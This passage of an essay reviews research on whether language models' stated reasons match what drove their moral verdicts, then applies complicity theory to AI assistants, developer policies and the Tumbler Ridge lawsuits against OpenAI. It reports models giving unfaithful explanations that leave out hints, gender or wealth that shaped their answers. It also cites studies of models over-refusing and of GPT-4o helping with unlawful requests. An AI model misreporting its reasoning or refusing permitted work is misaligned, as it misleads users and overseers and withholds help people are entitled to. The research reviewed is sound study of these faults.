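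Some switches to the hinted answer happen by chance, and faithful reasoning wouldn't credit the hint for those. If 20 of 100 switches were random, fully faithful reasoning would credit the hint in only 80. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a method for training models to reason more faithfully, reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a random change is unlikely to produce the hinted answer. It also uses only questions that the model answered correctly without the hint, and hints only at wrong answers.

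Acknowledgment rates vary widely among more recent models. Young tested 12 open models, some released as late as early 2026, on 498 multiple-choice questions and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures depend partly on what researchers count as an acknowledgment. In earlier work by Young, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

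The rates also describe the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which people often don't see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced open reasoning models, and reports that the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases but the final answer did so in only 33%. The 88% figure probably overstates how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, because it comes from a keyword search. Reasoning that said "the hint points to B, but I should ignore it" would count, even if the model then chose B because of the hint. The 33% figure is more relevant to someone who asks a chatbot whom to blame and reads only its answer.

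These percentages don't apply directly to judgments of blame. The questions were mostly academic, with correct answers, and the hints had nothing to do with the subject. In a blame case, a detail such as whether a child was hurt is part of the story, so a model may be less likely to leave it out of its justification. Acknowledgment also varies greatly with the type of hint. In another experiment that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

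One type of hint, in which the prompt suggests an answer, does resemble a real request for a verdict, such as a driver telling a chatbot "I think the other driver caused this." Across the 12 models Young tested, the reasoning acknowledged such hints in only 53.9% of the cases where the hint changed the answer. A similar failure is plausible when models assign blame, but someone would have to measure it. Hint tests also can't detect the opposite fault, in which a model cites a factor that made no difference.

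### Comparing effects with citations

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, looked for both faults. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to say who was more qualified for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it still chose the woman, now aged 54, in 70%. Its explanations often cited age, skills and traits, but never gender.

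To measure a factor's effect, the researchers compared the probability of each answer $y$ before the change, $P(y)$, with its probability afterwards, $P'(y)$:

$$\text{effect}=\sum_y P'(y)\ln\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}$$

The result is 0 if the probabilities stay the same, and it grows as the difference between them increases. For the nursing candidates, it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The citation rate for gender was 0. Matton and colleagues then correlated effects with citation rates across all the factors in a question. The table shows the overall scores, with 90% credible intervals, for 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams.

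| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to show that the oldest model was the most faithful. Background details such as time and place also raise the social bias scores because, like the weather in the flowerpot example, they had little effect and seldom appeared in explanations.

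Matton and colleagues asked GPT-4o about a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model must say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined. It always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03 on its answers, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o frequently chose the man asking for help. They suspect that safety training makes the model avoid judging people when a question mentions their social identity, although its explanation cited only the ambiguity of the evidence.

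In a medical question about a patient who had collapsed, her mental state when she arrived had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer (0.32). The model never cited it in its explanations, though it always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

The bake sale question is fairly close to blame, because it asks for a negative judgment of one of two people. A model might likewise call a conflict "ambiguous" because the story says one person belongs to a minority, when it would otherwise have blamed that person. The method would transfer easily, since researchers could replace the formula with the change in blame points. They have already measured that change for many factors, including gender, and would only need to collect justifications and count how often they cite each factor. Nobody seems to have published the full comparison for blame.

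### Reasons before and after a verdict

A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so reasons written after the verdict can't have influenced it, although they may still correctly describe what did. Reasons written before the verdict can influence it but don't necessarily do so.

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasons models gave before a verdict with those they gave after it, using 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can spare only one of two groups. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight types were consequentialist, appealing to results such as the number of lives saved, and eight were deontological, appealing to principles such as equal treatment or protecting the vulnerable. The percentages below are calculated from the reported gap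 between the two kinds.

| | Reasons first | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share of reasons | 53% | 62% |
| Preference for saving the larger group (0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Samway and colleagues say that reasoning before a verdict is mostly deontological, but on these averages it was almost evenly split. The shift towards consequentialist reasons after a verdict is clearer. Models appealed more to results when they saved fewer people. This is possible because the consequentialist reasons include a person's future contribution to society, which can justify saving one doctor instead of five criminals.

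The types of reasons a model gave also predicted its choices better when the reasons came first. Samway and colleagues take this to suggest that such reasons are more faithful, though they accept that they can't establish causality. The suggestion is reasonable, but the evidence is weak. The correlations are across models, so they show that models whose reasons mention the number of lives more often also tend to save more people, but not what decided any particular case. Putting the reasons first also changed the choices, so the reasons given before and after choosing often supported different verdicts.

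Editing the reasoning would be a more direct test. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut short Claude models' reasoning, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the final answer varied substantially by task. To test blame judgments, researchers could let a model reason about the tenant, change "she didn't see the child" to "she saw the child" in its reasoning, and have it continue from there to a rating. If the rating never changed, that sentence was probably not influencing it.

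Longer deliberation doesn't seem to make moral verdicts much more stable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports only limited gains in everyday conflicts, which are closer to questions of blame than trolley problems are.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Studies of moral judgment more often compare models' reasons with people's than with what influenced the models' own verdicts. In *MoCa*, for instance, a model could identify the factors in a story without reaching human-like verdicts. Models can also reach the usual human verdict but give different reasons from people.

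In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and seven models judge 500 short cases, some about whether an excuse for neglecting a duty was reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of human annotators in 88% to 89% of cases. For some cases, people and models also chose from a list of ten moral principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. The researchers measured overlap as the number of principles two answers shared, divided by the number that appeared in either.

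For everyday acts that someone had judged wrong, the reasons given by a person and a model had an average overlap of 0.35. Overlap between two people was also low, at 0.42. Among the three leading models it was 0.69, so the clearest difference is that these models give much more uniform reasons than people do. The 0.35 figure includes smaller models, which may have lowered it.

Models and people can also reach similar verdicts while attributing different motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a doctor who either keeps quiet about fraudulent billing or reports it. Both people and five models generally rated the doctor's character higher when the doctor reported the fraud. The models also rated the doctor's wish to help others as stronger, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale, while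 people's ratings of that motive didn't change (−0.01). People became more likely to suspect hostility towards a colleague (0.66), but the models' ratings of hostility showed no consistent change.

This is relevant to the path model, in which the reasons behind an intentional act affect blame. But judging character is different from assigning blame, and the motive ratings are only additional answers. Wu and Dreher point out that participants and models rated motives and character together, so the results don't show that either rating produced the other.

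Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) see a more direct conflict between models' reasons and their choices. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, they gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including one about a man who considers stealing a drug to save his wife. They sorted the answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% for people. Several models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, combined high-stage reasons with choices that the researchers considered typical of a lower stage. However, Kohlberg's stages describe how someone reasons, and people at different stages can make the same choice, so a principled argument for obeying the law isn't necessarily inconsistent.

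### Good reasons on the page

A justification can also be excellent and still reveal little about what drove the verdict. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) divides moral competence into five parts: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, explaining why they matter, combining them into a clear judgment and noticing what information is missing. In the study, 590 people compared responses that six models and members of the public had written to 12 published stories.

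GPT-4o did best at picking out relevant features, with an advantage that implies raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers used 12 new stories in which irrelevant details surrounded the important ones. On these, raters would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer only about 41% of the time, although it had beaten the human answers on the published stories. The researchers chose the best of several human answers to each story, so the models were compared with fairly good answers. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, which may mean that the raters couldn't always recognise careful reasoning.

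These results show how good the answers are, but they can't show why a model reached its verdict. Suppose two models both write, "She knew the pot was loose and left it there, so she is to blame." One would have excused her if the pot had been secure, while the other blames any tenant whose pot hurts someone. Raters would give both models full marks, because the difference appears only when researchers change the story.

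Kilov and colleagues asked each model to divide 100 points among the features it had identified, according to their importance. Researchers could compare these points with the measured effect of each factor, which would be more precise than counting citations. If the model in the flowerpot example described its own judgments accurately, it would give about 67 points to the outcome, 22 to intent and 11 to duty, in proportion to their effects. However, the effects also depend on how much the researchers change each factor. For example, a child's death would probably not change the ratings by the same amount as a bruise.

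### Does a justification have to be faithful?

Perhaps an unfaithful justification is good enough if its argument is sound. A proof is valid regardless of how its author came to believe the theorem. Machidon and colleagues treat models' stated reasons similarly, as grounds that people can inspect and contest rather than as evidence of how the model works. If a chatbot says that the tenant is to blame because the pot had wobbled all week and she knew it, the car's owner can check both claims. If they are true, they are good reasons to blame her, regardless of how the model reached its verdict.

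Models' arguments can be persuasive. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which people rated models' moral justifications as comparable to or better than those of professional ethicists.

But the nursing example shows why a good argument may not be enough. When the woman was 26, one of GPT-3.5's explanations was that only she was described as good at solving problems. When she was 54, another was that her age probably brought more experience. Each argument is acceptable on its own, but together they suggest that the model would have produced a reason to prefer the woman in either case. An employer who asked only once would not notice this.

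Blame adds a further difficulty because it comes in degrees. The wobbling pot may justify blaming the tenant without justifying a rating of 8 instead of 5. If the other three points were added because a child happened to be passing, the tenant can't object to them when the justification leaves out the child. She might also prove that the pot had never wobbled and find that the rating hardly changed, because it had never depended on that claim.

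A sound argument is therefore enough for someone who wants points to consider before making up their own mind, but not for an insurer who relies on the rating itself. The insurer could at least remove the stated reason from the account of the accident and ask again in several new conversations, to allow for chance. If the tenant's blame doesn't fall, the rating probably didn't depend on that reason.

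## How assistants judge their own part in harm done by others

Suppose the tenant asks a chatbot how to take off the bracket holding her flowerpot to the balcony railing. It tells her which nuts to undo, and the next day she tips the loose pot onto a neighbour. She chose to do it, so most of the blame is hers. But a person who had given her the same help might share some of it, depending on what they knew. Responsibility for contributing to a wrong that another agent commits is called complicity.

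### What makes a helper complicit

The tenant's free choice comes between the help and the injury. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that lawyers and ordinary people usually treat a free and informed act as the start of a new chain of causes. On that view, the tenant, not her helper, caused the injury. By the same reasoning, someone who hands a murderer a gun would often escape liability under the ordinary rules of causation. The law avoids this result by holding accomplices liable for the other person's crime, whether or not they caused it.

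The helper must still contribute something, however small. In an 1894 Alabama case, a judge named Tally knew that his wife's brothers were chasing a man to kill him. Tally telegraphed an operator to stop a warning from reaching the victim. The court held that help counts if it made the killing easier, even if the man would have died without it. A helper therefore can't escape liability by showing that the same help was available elsewhere.

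The philosopher Christopher Kutz reaches a similar conclusion in *Complicity* (2000), using the bombing of Dresden as an example. So many aircraft took part that no single airman made much difference to the destruction. Kutz holds that someone who intends to do their part in a joint act is accountable for what the group does, whatever difference their part made. This explains why the airmen are accountable better than it explains why a shop assistant would be who sells the tenant a spanner, knowing her plan but not caring about it. The shop assistant doesn't intend to take part in a joint act, so Kutz needs another ground for blaming them.

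Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree. Their account is roughly

$$\text{blame}=R\times B\times C+R\times P$$

where $R$ is how responsible the helper is for contributing, $B$ is how bad the wrong is, $C$ is how much the help contributed, and $P$ is how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. $R$ depends on what the helper knew and how freely they acted. A helper who had no way of knowing about the plan has an $R$ close to 0, which removes both terms. The indifferent shop assistant has no shared purpose but still gets some blame from the first term. Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula is only useful for showing how they combine.

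Lepora and Goodin also accept that complicity is sometimes justified. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid agencies ran refugee camps that the organisers of the killing partly controlled, and some of the food strengthened the organisers. The agencies knew this but didn't share the organisers' aim. If the agencies had left, they would have stopped contributing to the wrong, but the other refugees would have been left without food.

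### Is knowledge enough?

American courts have disagreed since at least the 1930s about whether someone who knowingly helps with a crime, but has no stake in it, is guilty as an accomplice. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Judge Learned Hand held that an accomplice must take part in the crime and want to bring it about. Peoni had sold counterfeit notes to a man who sold them on, and Hand found that Peoni had no stake in what the next buyer did. Two years later, in *Backun v. United States*, another federal court thought knowledge could be enough. It observed that a man who sells a gun to someone he knows is planning a murder would hardly escape conviction by showing that he had charged the full price.

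An early draft of the *Model Penal Code* covered people who knowingly gave substantial help, but the final text requires the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime. English courts have tended to treat knowledge as enough. In a 1960 case, Bainbridge bought cutting equipment that thieves later used to break into a bank. The court held that he could be guilty without knowing which bank or on what date, as long as he knew they planned that type of crime. Only suspecting that they planned something illegal would not have been enough.

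Requiring purpose protects ordinary trade, because shopkeepers don't have to refuse every customer they have doubts about. But it also protects the gun dealer in *Backun*. A California court suggested a compromise in *People v. Lauria* (1967), a conspiracy case. The owner of a telephone answering service knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. The court thought this knowledge alone didn't prove he shared their purpose, but that knowledge might be enough if a supplier knew his goods would serve a very serious crime. This seems the best of the three positions for an assistant, which handles many harmless requests and a few terrible ones.

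### One request in three versions

In each version below, the tenant asks how to remove the bracket, gets the same instructions and then injures her neighbour. The versions differ only in what the helper knows. The verdicts apply to a human helper.

| | No stated aim | Suspicious aim | Declared aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she adds | Nothing | The man below deserves a fright, and he sits outside at noon | She wants the pot to hit him |
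| What the helper knows | Nothing about a plan | Enough to suspect one | Her aim |
| Accomplice if the law requires purpose? | No | No, unless the helper wants him hurt | No, unless the helper wants him hurt |
| Accomplice if knowledge is enough? | No | Probably not | Yes |

The information is the same in each case, and the asker could get it from any hardware shop. Someone who considered only what difference their answer makes would therefore have no more reason to refuse the declared attacker than the gardener, but most people would probably refuse the attacker anyway.

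The suspicious version is the hardest. New York's lesser offence of criminal facilitation covers someone who believes they are probably helping a person who intends to commit a crime. Even then, the helper would have to think an attack was likely, and people who complain about a neighbour usually don't intend to attack them.

Responsibility also depends on when the helper learns of the plan. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a man who joined a drug deal could be an accomplice to the use of a gun in it only if he learned about the gun in time to walk away. If the tenant announces her aim after the chatbot has explained the bracket, the explanation was innocent, but any further help would not be.

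### The developers' rules

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* plays a similar role for the models behind ChatGPT. The OpenAI rules discussed here are from the October 2025 version, which the company has since revised. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended, so these policies aren't evidence of what the models do.

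Anthropic generally treats harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that Claude facilitates and another person freely commits. In its example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. That verdict is right, but the locksmiths differ in what they know as well as what they do, because the teacher presumably doesn't know what the student is planning. If the student had asked for a lesson on the lock of a particular house whose owner was on holiday, the difference in culpability would be much smaller.

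Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for things it does unprompted than for things someone asked it to do. In Anthropic's example, a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments on his own initiative is more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. But the client who gives the instructions is also the person who loses the money. When a user asks for help hurting someone else, the victim hasn't agreed to anything, so the instruction is a much weaker excuse. Anthropic lists consent as a separate consideration, which accounts for this difference if Claude considers both together.

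OpenAI relies more on the user's stated aim. Its models should refuse to help someone who indicates illicit intent, even if they would have given the same information in another context, because helping would be "an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior". In the main example, a user says they want to build a spherical bomb and asks for its volume to work out how much explosive to buy. The model should refuse, and it shouldn't then give the volume of an ordinary sphere of the same size. If a user simply asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should calculate it.

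The formula for a sphere is easy to find in textbooks, so refusing to give it prevents almost no harm. OpenAI's reason for refusing is that the model would be taking part, which is closer to Kutz's view than to a calculation of consequences. In a similar example from Anthropic, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who wants the knife to kill his sister. Claude may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if he then claims to be joking.

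### Users who lie, and questions a model doesn't ask

The tenant could also say that she is repainting the railing. Anthropic holds that a user who gives false context to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for the result, and that Claude has behaved reasonably if it acted on a sensible reading of what it was told. This fits both the path model's emphasis on foresight and the law of complicity, in which a deceived helper lacks the knowledge needed to be complicit.

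It is less clear how much a helper is obliged to check. OpenAI tells its models to assume the best when intent is unclear, and never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. A person who followed that policy might seem wilfully blind. Courts often treat people who strongly suspect a fact, and deliberately avoid confirming it, as if they knew it. But the policy is easier to defend for a chatbot, which can't verify the answer. Asking would mostly burden honest users, because anyone with a bad aim could lie.

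A model that infers what people want can also get it wrong. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, gives the example of an assistant that mistakes a user's frustration with their boss for a wish to send a resignation email. A model could similarly misread the suspicious version of the tenant's request and treat an angry gardener as an attacker. Street adds that a model shouldn't act on a user's desire to harm another person, even if it has understood that desire perfectly.

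### One answer for everyone who might ask

Claude receives similar messages from many people and can't tell the senders apart, so Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 users sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, but it can help with others even if most senders intend harm, because those senders could do little damage with the help.

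We can write this as a rule. Let $p$ be the share of senders who intend harm, $u$ the amount by which the answer raises such a sender's chance of success, $H$ the size of the harm, and $b$ the benefit to each honest sender. Answering does more good than harm when

$$(1-p)\,b>p\,u\,H$$

The following figures for the bracket are invented. An honest sender gains 1 unit, and an injury is a loss of 10,000 units. The answer raises an attacker's chance of success by only one in a thousand, because the information is easy to find.

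| Version | Attackers per 1,000 senders | Total benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated aim | 1 | 999 | 10 |
| Suspicious aim | 200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Declared aim | 900 | 100 | 9,000 |

With these numbers, Claude should answer if no more than about 90 of the 1,000 are attackers. The tenant's extra sentence changes the right response because it changes who is likely to be asking, though it proves nothing about her.

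If $u$ is 0, the expected harm is 0 in every row, and the rule favours answering even the declared attacker because doing so helps the 100 people who were joking. Neither company accepts this result. Anthropic counts the free availability of information as a reason to help, but adds that it would be out of character for Claude to provide, "without hesitation", step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases, even if the user could find them elsewhere. Both companies therefore weigh the consequences and separately consider what a decent helper would take part in.

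The excuse that someone could get the same help elsewhere is also weaker for a model than for a shop assistant, because a model's decision applies to every similar conversation. One soldier who refuses to fire on protesters may change nothing, but if every soldier refuses, nobody fires. Anthropic uses this comparison when it asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed.

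OpenAI gives most weight to whether sensitive material is already available when users supply it themselves. Its models may translate or summarise such text because the user already has it, so doing so adds little risk. They must not add dangerous details or correct a harmful plan, because either would be a real contribution to harm.

The table sets the main rules beside the elements of complicity.

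| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Element of complicity | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct or facilitated harm | Direct harm is generally worse | Models must not facilitate or encourage illicit acts | Contribution; the other person's free choice | How far knowing the plan narrows the gap |
| Instructed or unprompted acts | Unprompted acts face a higher standard | Models should warn of imminent danger without overstepping | Who chose the act | Whether the person instructing is the one at risk |
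| False context | The user takes on part of the responsibility | Models should assume good intentions if the aim is unclear | Knowledge | How much a helper should check |
| Everyone who might ask | Claude should choose the best response for all likely senders | Models should typically help if the aim is unclear | Likelihood of misuse; availability | What the helper owes to one identifiable victim |

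Kutz and the *Model Penal Code* treat shared purpose as central, but it hardly appears in these rules. This is sensible if a model has no purposes of its own beyond being helpful, or none that anyone can check. But a model can still appear to share a person's purpose, for instance by cheering the tenant on. OpenAI's ban on encouraging illicit behaviour covers this, and such encouragement probably deserves more attention than a neutral fact about a bracket.

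The rules also barely cover help that has already been given. Under the *Model Penal Code*, an accomplice can escape liability by making the help useless or warning the police in time. A chatbot that learns of the tenant's plan only after helping her can urge her to stop, but it usually can't do much more. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user reports a stranger outside the house, and OpenAI marks a reply in which the model contacts the police itself as "overstepping". The tenant's case is different because the frightened user could call the police, while a would-be attacker won't report herself. Anthropic's absolute prohibitions limit what Claude may do and don't require it to stop other people. Any warning to the neighbour would therefore have to come from the company.

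### Do assistants respond to what they are told?

The closest experiments measure whether models help with wrongdoing, not whom they blame for it. In *LLMs' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues used real court cases to write 269 scenarios in which users wanted help with something unlawful. GPT-4o helped in nearly half of the scenarios. That is a poor result for a model whose developer tells it to refuse. However, newer models have replaced GPT-4o, and "unlawful" covers many acts much less serious than injuring someone.

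Other evidence suggests that models refuse too much. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) paired questionable requests with descriptions of who was asking and in what setting. The setting strongly affected whether people thought an answer was safe. Models' responses often didn't match people's judgments, particularly when commercial models received requests in safe settings. The same model can refuse too much and too little. If it reacts mainly to alarming words, it will refuse a nurse who asks about overdoses and help a swindler who writes politely.

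OpenAI has moved away from relying on intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan and colleagues describe training GPT-5 to base its response on whether the answer would be safe instead of whether the user seems malicious. They report that this made the model safer, especially on requests that could have good or bad uses, and more helpful. The approach suits dangerous information, whose risk depends on how much detail the answer contains. It gives less guidance in the bracket case, where the answer is harmless and only the tenant's aim is wrong.

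None of these experiments isolates the elements of complicity, and nobody seems to have published one that varies how easily a user could find the help elsewhere. There also seems to be no published test of whether assistants judge themselves as they would judge a human helper. Okada and colleagues come closest, but their agents were partners in a task, not helpers in someone else's wrongdoing.

A test could use the three versions of the tenant's request, adding to each either that the instructions were on the packet or that she had found them nowhere else. In every version, the helper has already answered and the neighbour is hurt. The helper would be the model itself, a different company's chatbot or a hardware shop's employee who answers anonymous emails. An employee behind a counter would be a bad comparison because he could see the tenant's face, ask her questions and phone the police,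 so he could do more to prevent the harm. If the model blamed the employee more than itself for the same email, it would be applying a double standard.

Researchers would also have to separate such judgments from trained phrases. A model that gives itself no blame because "I am only a program" hasn't judged the case. By the same reasoning, it should give the other company's chatbot no blame, which would be easy to check. Researchers should also compare the ratings with what the model does when it receives the request, since a model might always refuse an attacker who declares his intent and still rate a helper who complied as blameless.

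### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Courts are now considering a real case about what OpenAI knew before a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence, but it didn't tell the police. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reports that the company has admitted she got round the ban with a second account.

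The first seven lawsuits in California came in April. They allege that OpenAI's safety team advised managers to alert the authorities, and that ChatGPT was defective because it neither challenged Van Rootselaar nor steered her towards help, according to Ta Nea's *Οικογένειες θυμάτων μηνύουν την OpenAI για χρήση του ChatGPT από τον δράστη* (2026). In September, the government of British Columbia sued for negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. There were 41 suits by November. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, and the accounts conflict in places. One victim's mother says that 12 employees wanted to contact the police, while the plaintiffs mention two, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

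The claim of aiding and abetting looks hard to prove from what is public. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against social media companies over an Islamic State attack in Istanbul. The companies knew that the group used their services, but the Court held that this didn't amount to knowingly giving substantial help with the attack. That case concerned a federal terrorism statute, so it doesn't settle this one. OpenAI also allegedly knew something about a particular person, whereas Twitter knew only that terrorists were among its users. But an accomplice must normally do something to help, and failing to make a phone call counts as help only if there was a duty to make it.

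The negligence claim depends on that duty too. People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. California made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which a patient had told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. One plaintiff invoked the therapists' duty. OpenAI answered in November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, an argument Field (2026) also reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*.

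In the path model's terms, the province's claim that one call could have prevented the shooting is about capacity, while OpenAI's main defence is about obligation. The company also disputes what it knew. It says it notifies the police when conversations show an imminent and credible risk to others, and that it concluded this account didn't meet its threshold. According to Infobae, OpenAI's lawyers add that from November 2025 the account's average use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

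The lack of any mention of the school is a good reply to the charge that OpenAI knew of this attack, but a weaker one to the charge that it knew Van Rootselaar was dangerous. Bainbridge could be guilty without knowing which bank was the target, and a police officer could have visited Van Rootselaar without knowing where she might strike. If employees did read the conversations and judge the threat credible, as the plaintiffs claim, OpenAI also can't compare itself to a company that never read the warnings it held.

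Its threshold for reporting users is nevertheless a policy for everyone whose conversations look similar, just as Claude's answer to a message is a policy for the 1,000 people who might send it. Lowering the threshold would send police to the homes of novelists and angry teenagers, and could stop troubled people from confiding in a chatbot that might persuade them to seek help. Jurors will know about the one user who went on to kill and probably little about the others, and hindsight distorts judgments of negligence most in that situation. A fair test would give people a sample of flagged accounts, including this user's with no mention of the killing, and ask which they would have reported.

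OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police, though the company denies it had a legal duty to do so. These positions are consistent, since someone can be morally at fault for failing to do something the law didn't require. OpenAI has also argued that American free speech law protects the conversations and that ChatGPT is a service, not a product.

OpenAI is defending a related set of cases in Florida over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known his plans. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports its argument that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information. This defense rests on the gunman's free choice. It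 works for facts given to a user with no apparent harmful aim, but it wouldn't excuse encouraging him or giving facts to someone who had stated a harmful aim.

People outside the case still don't know which of these ChatGPT supplied in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI wants the full record of the account to stay sealed because it says publishing it might harm the Canadian police investigation. The province and the school district reply that this would hide more than 4,000 pages, and propose blacking out only the sensitive parts. The judge is scheduled to hear a newspaper publisher's request to open the records and OpenAI's request to move the case to British Columbia on 17 December 2026.
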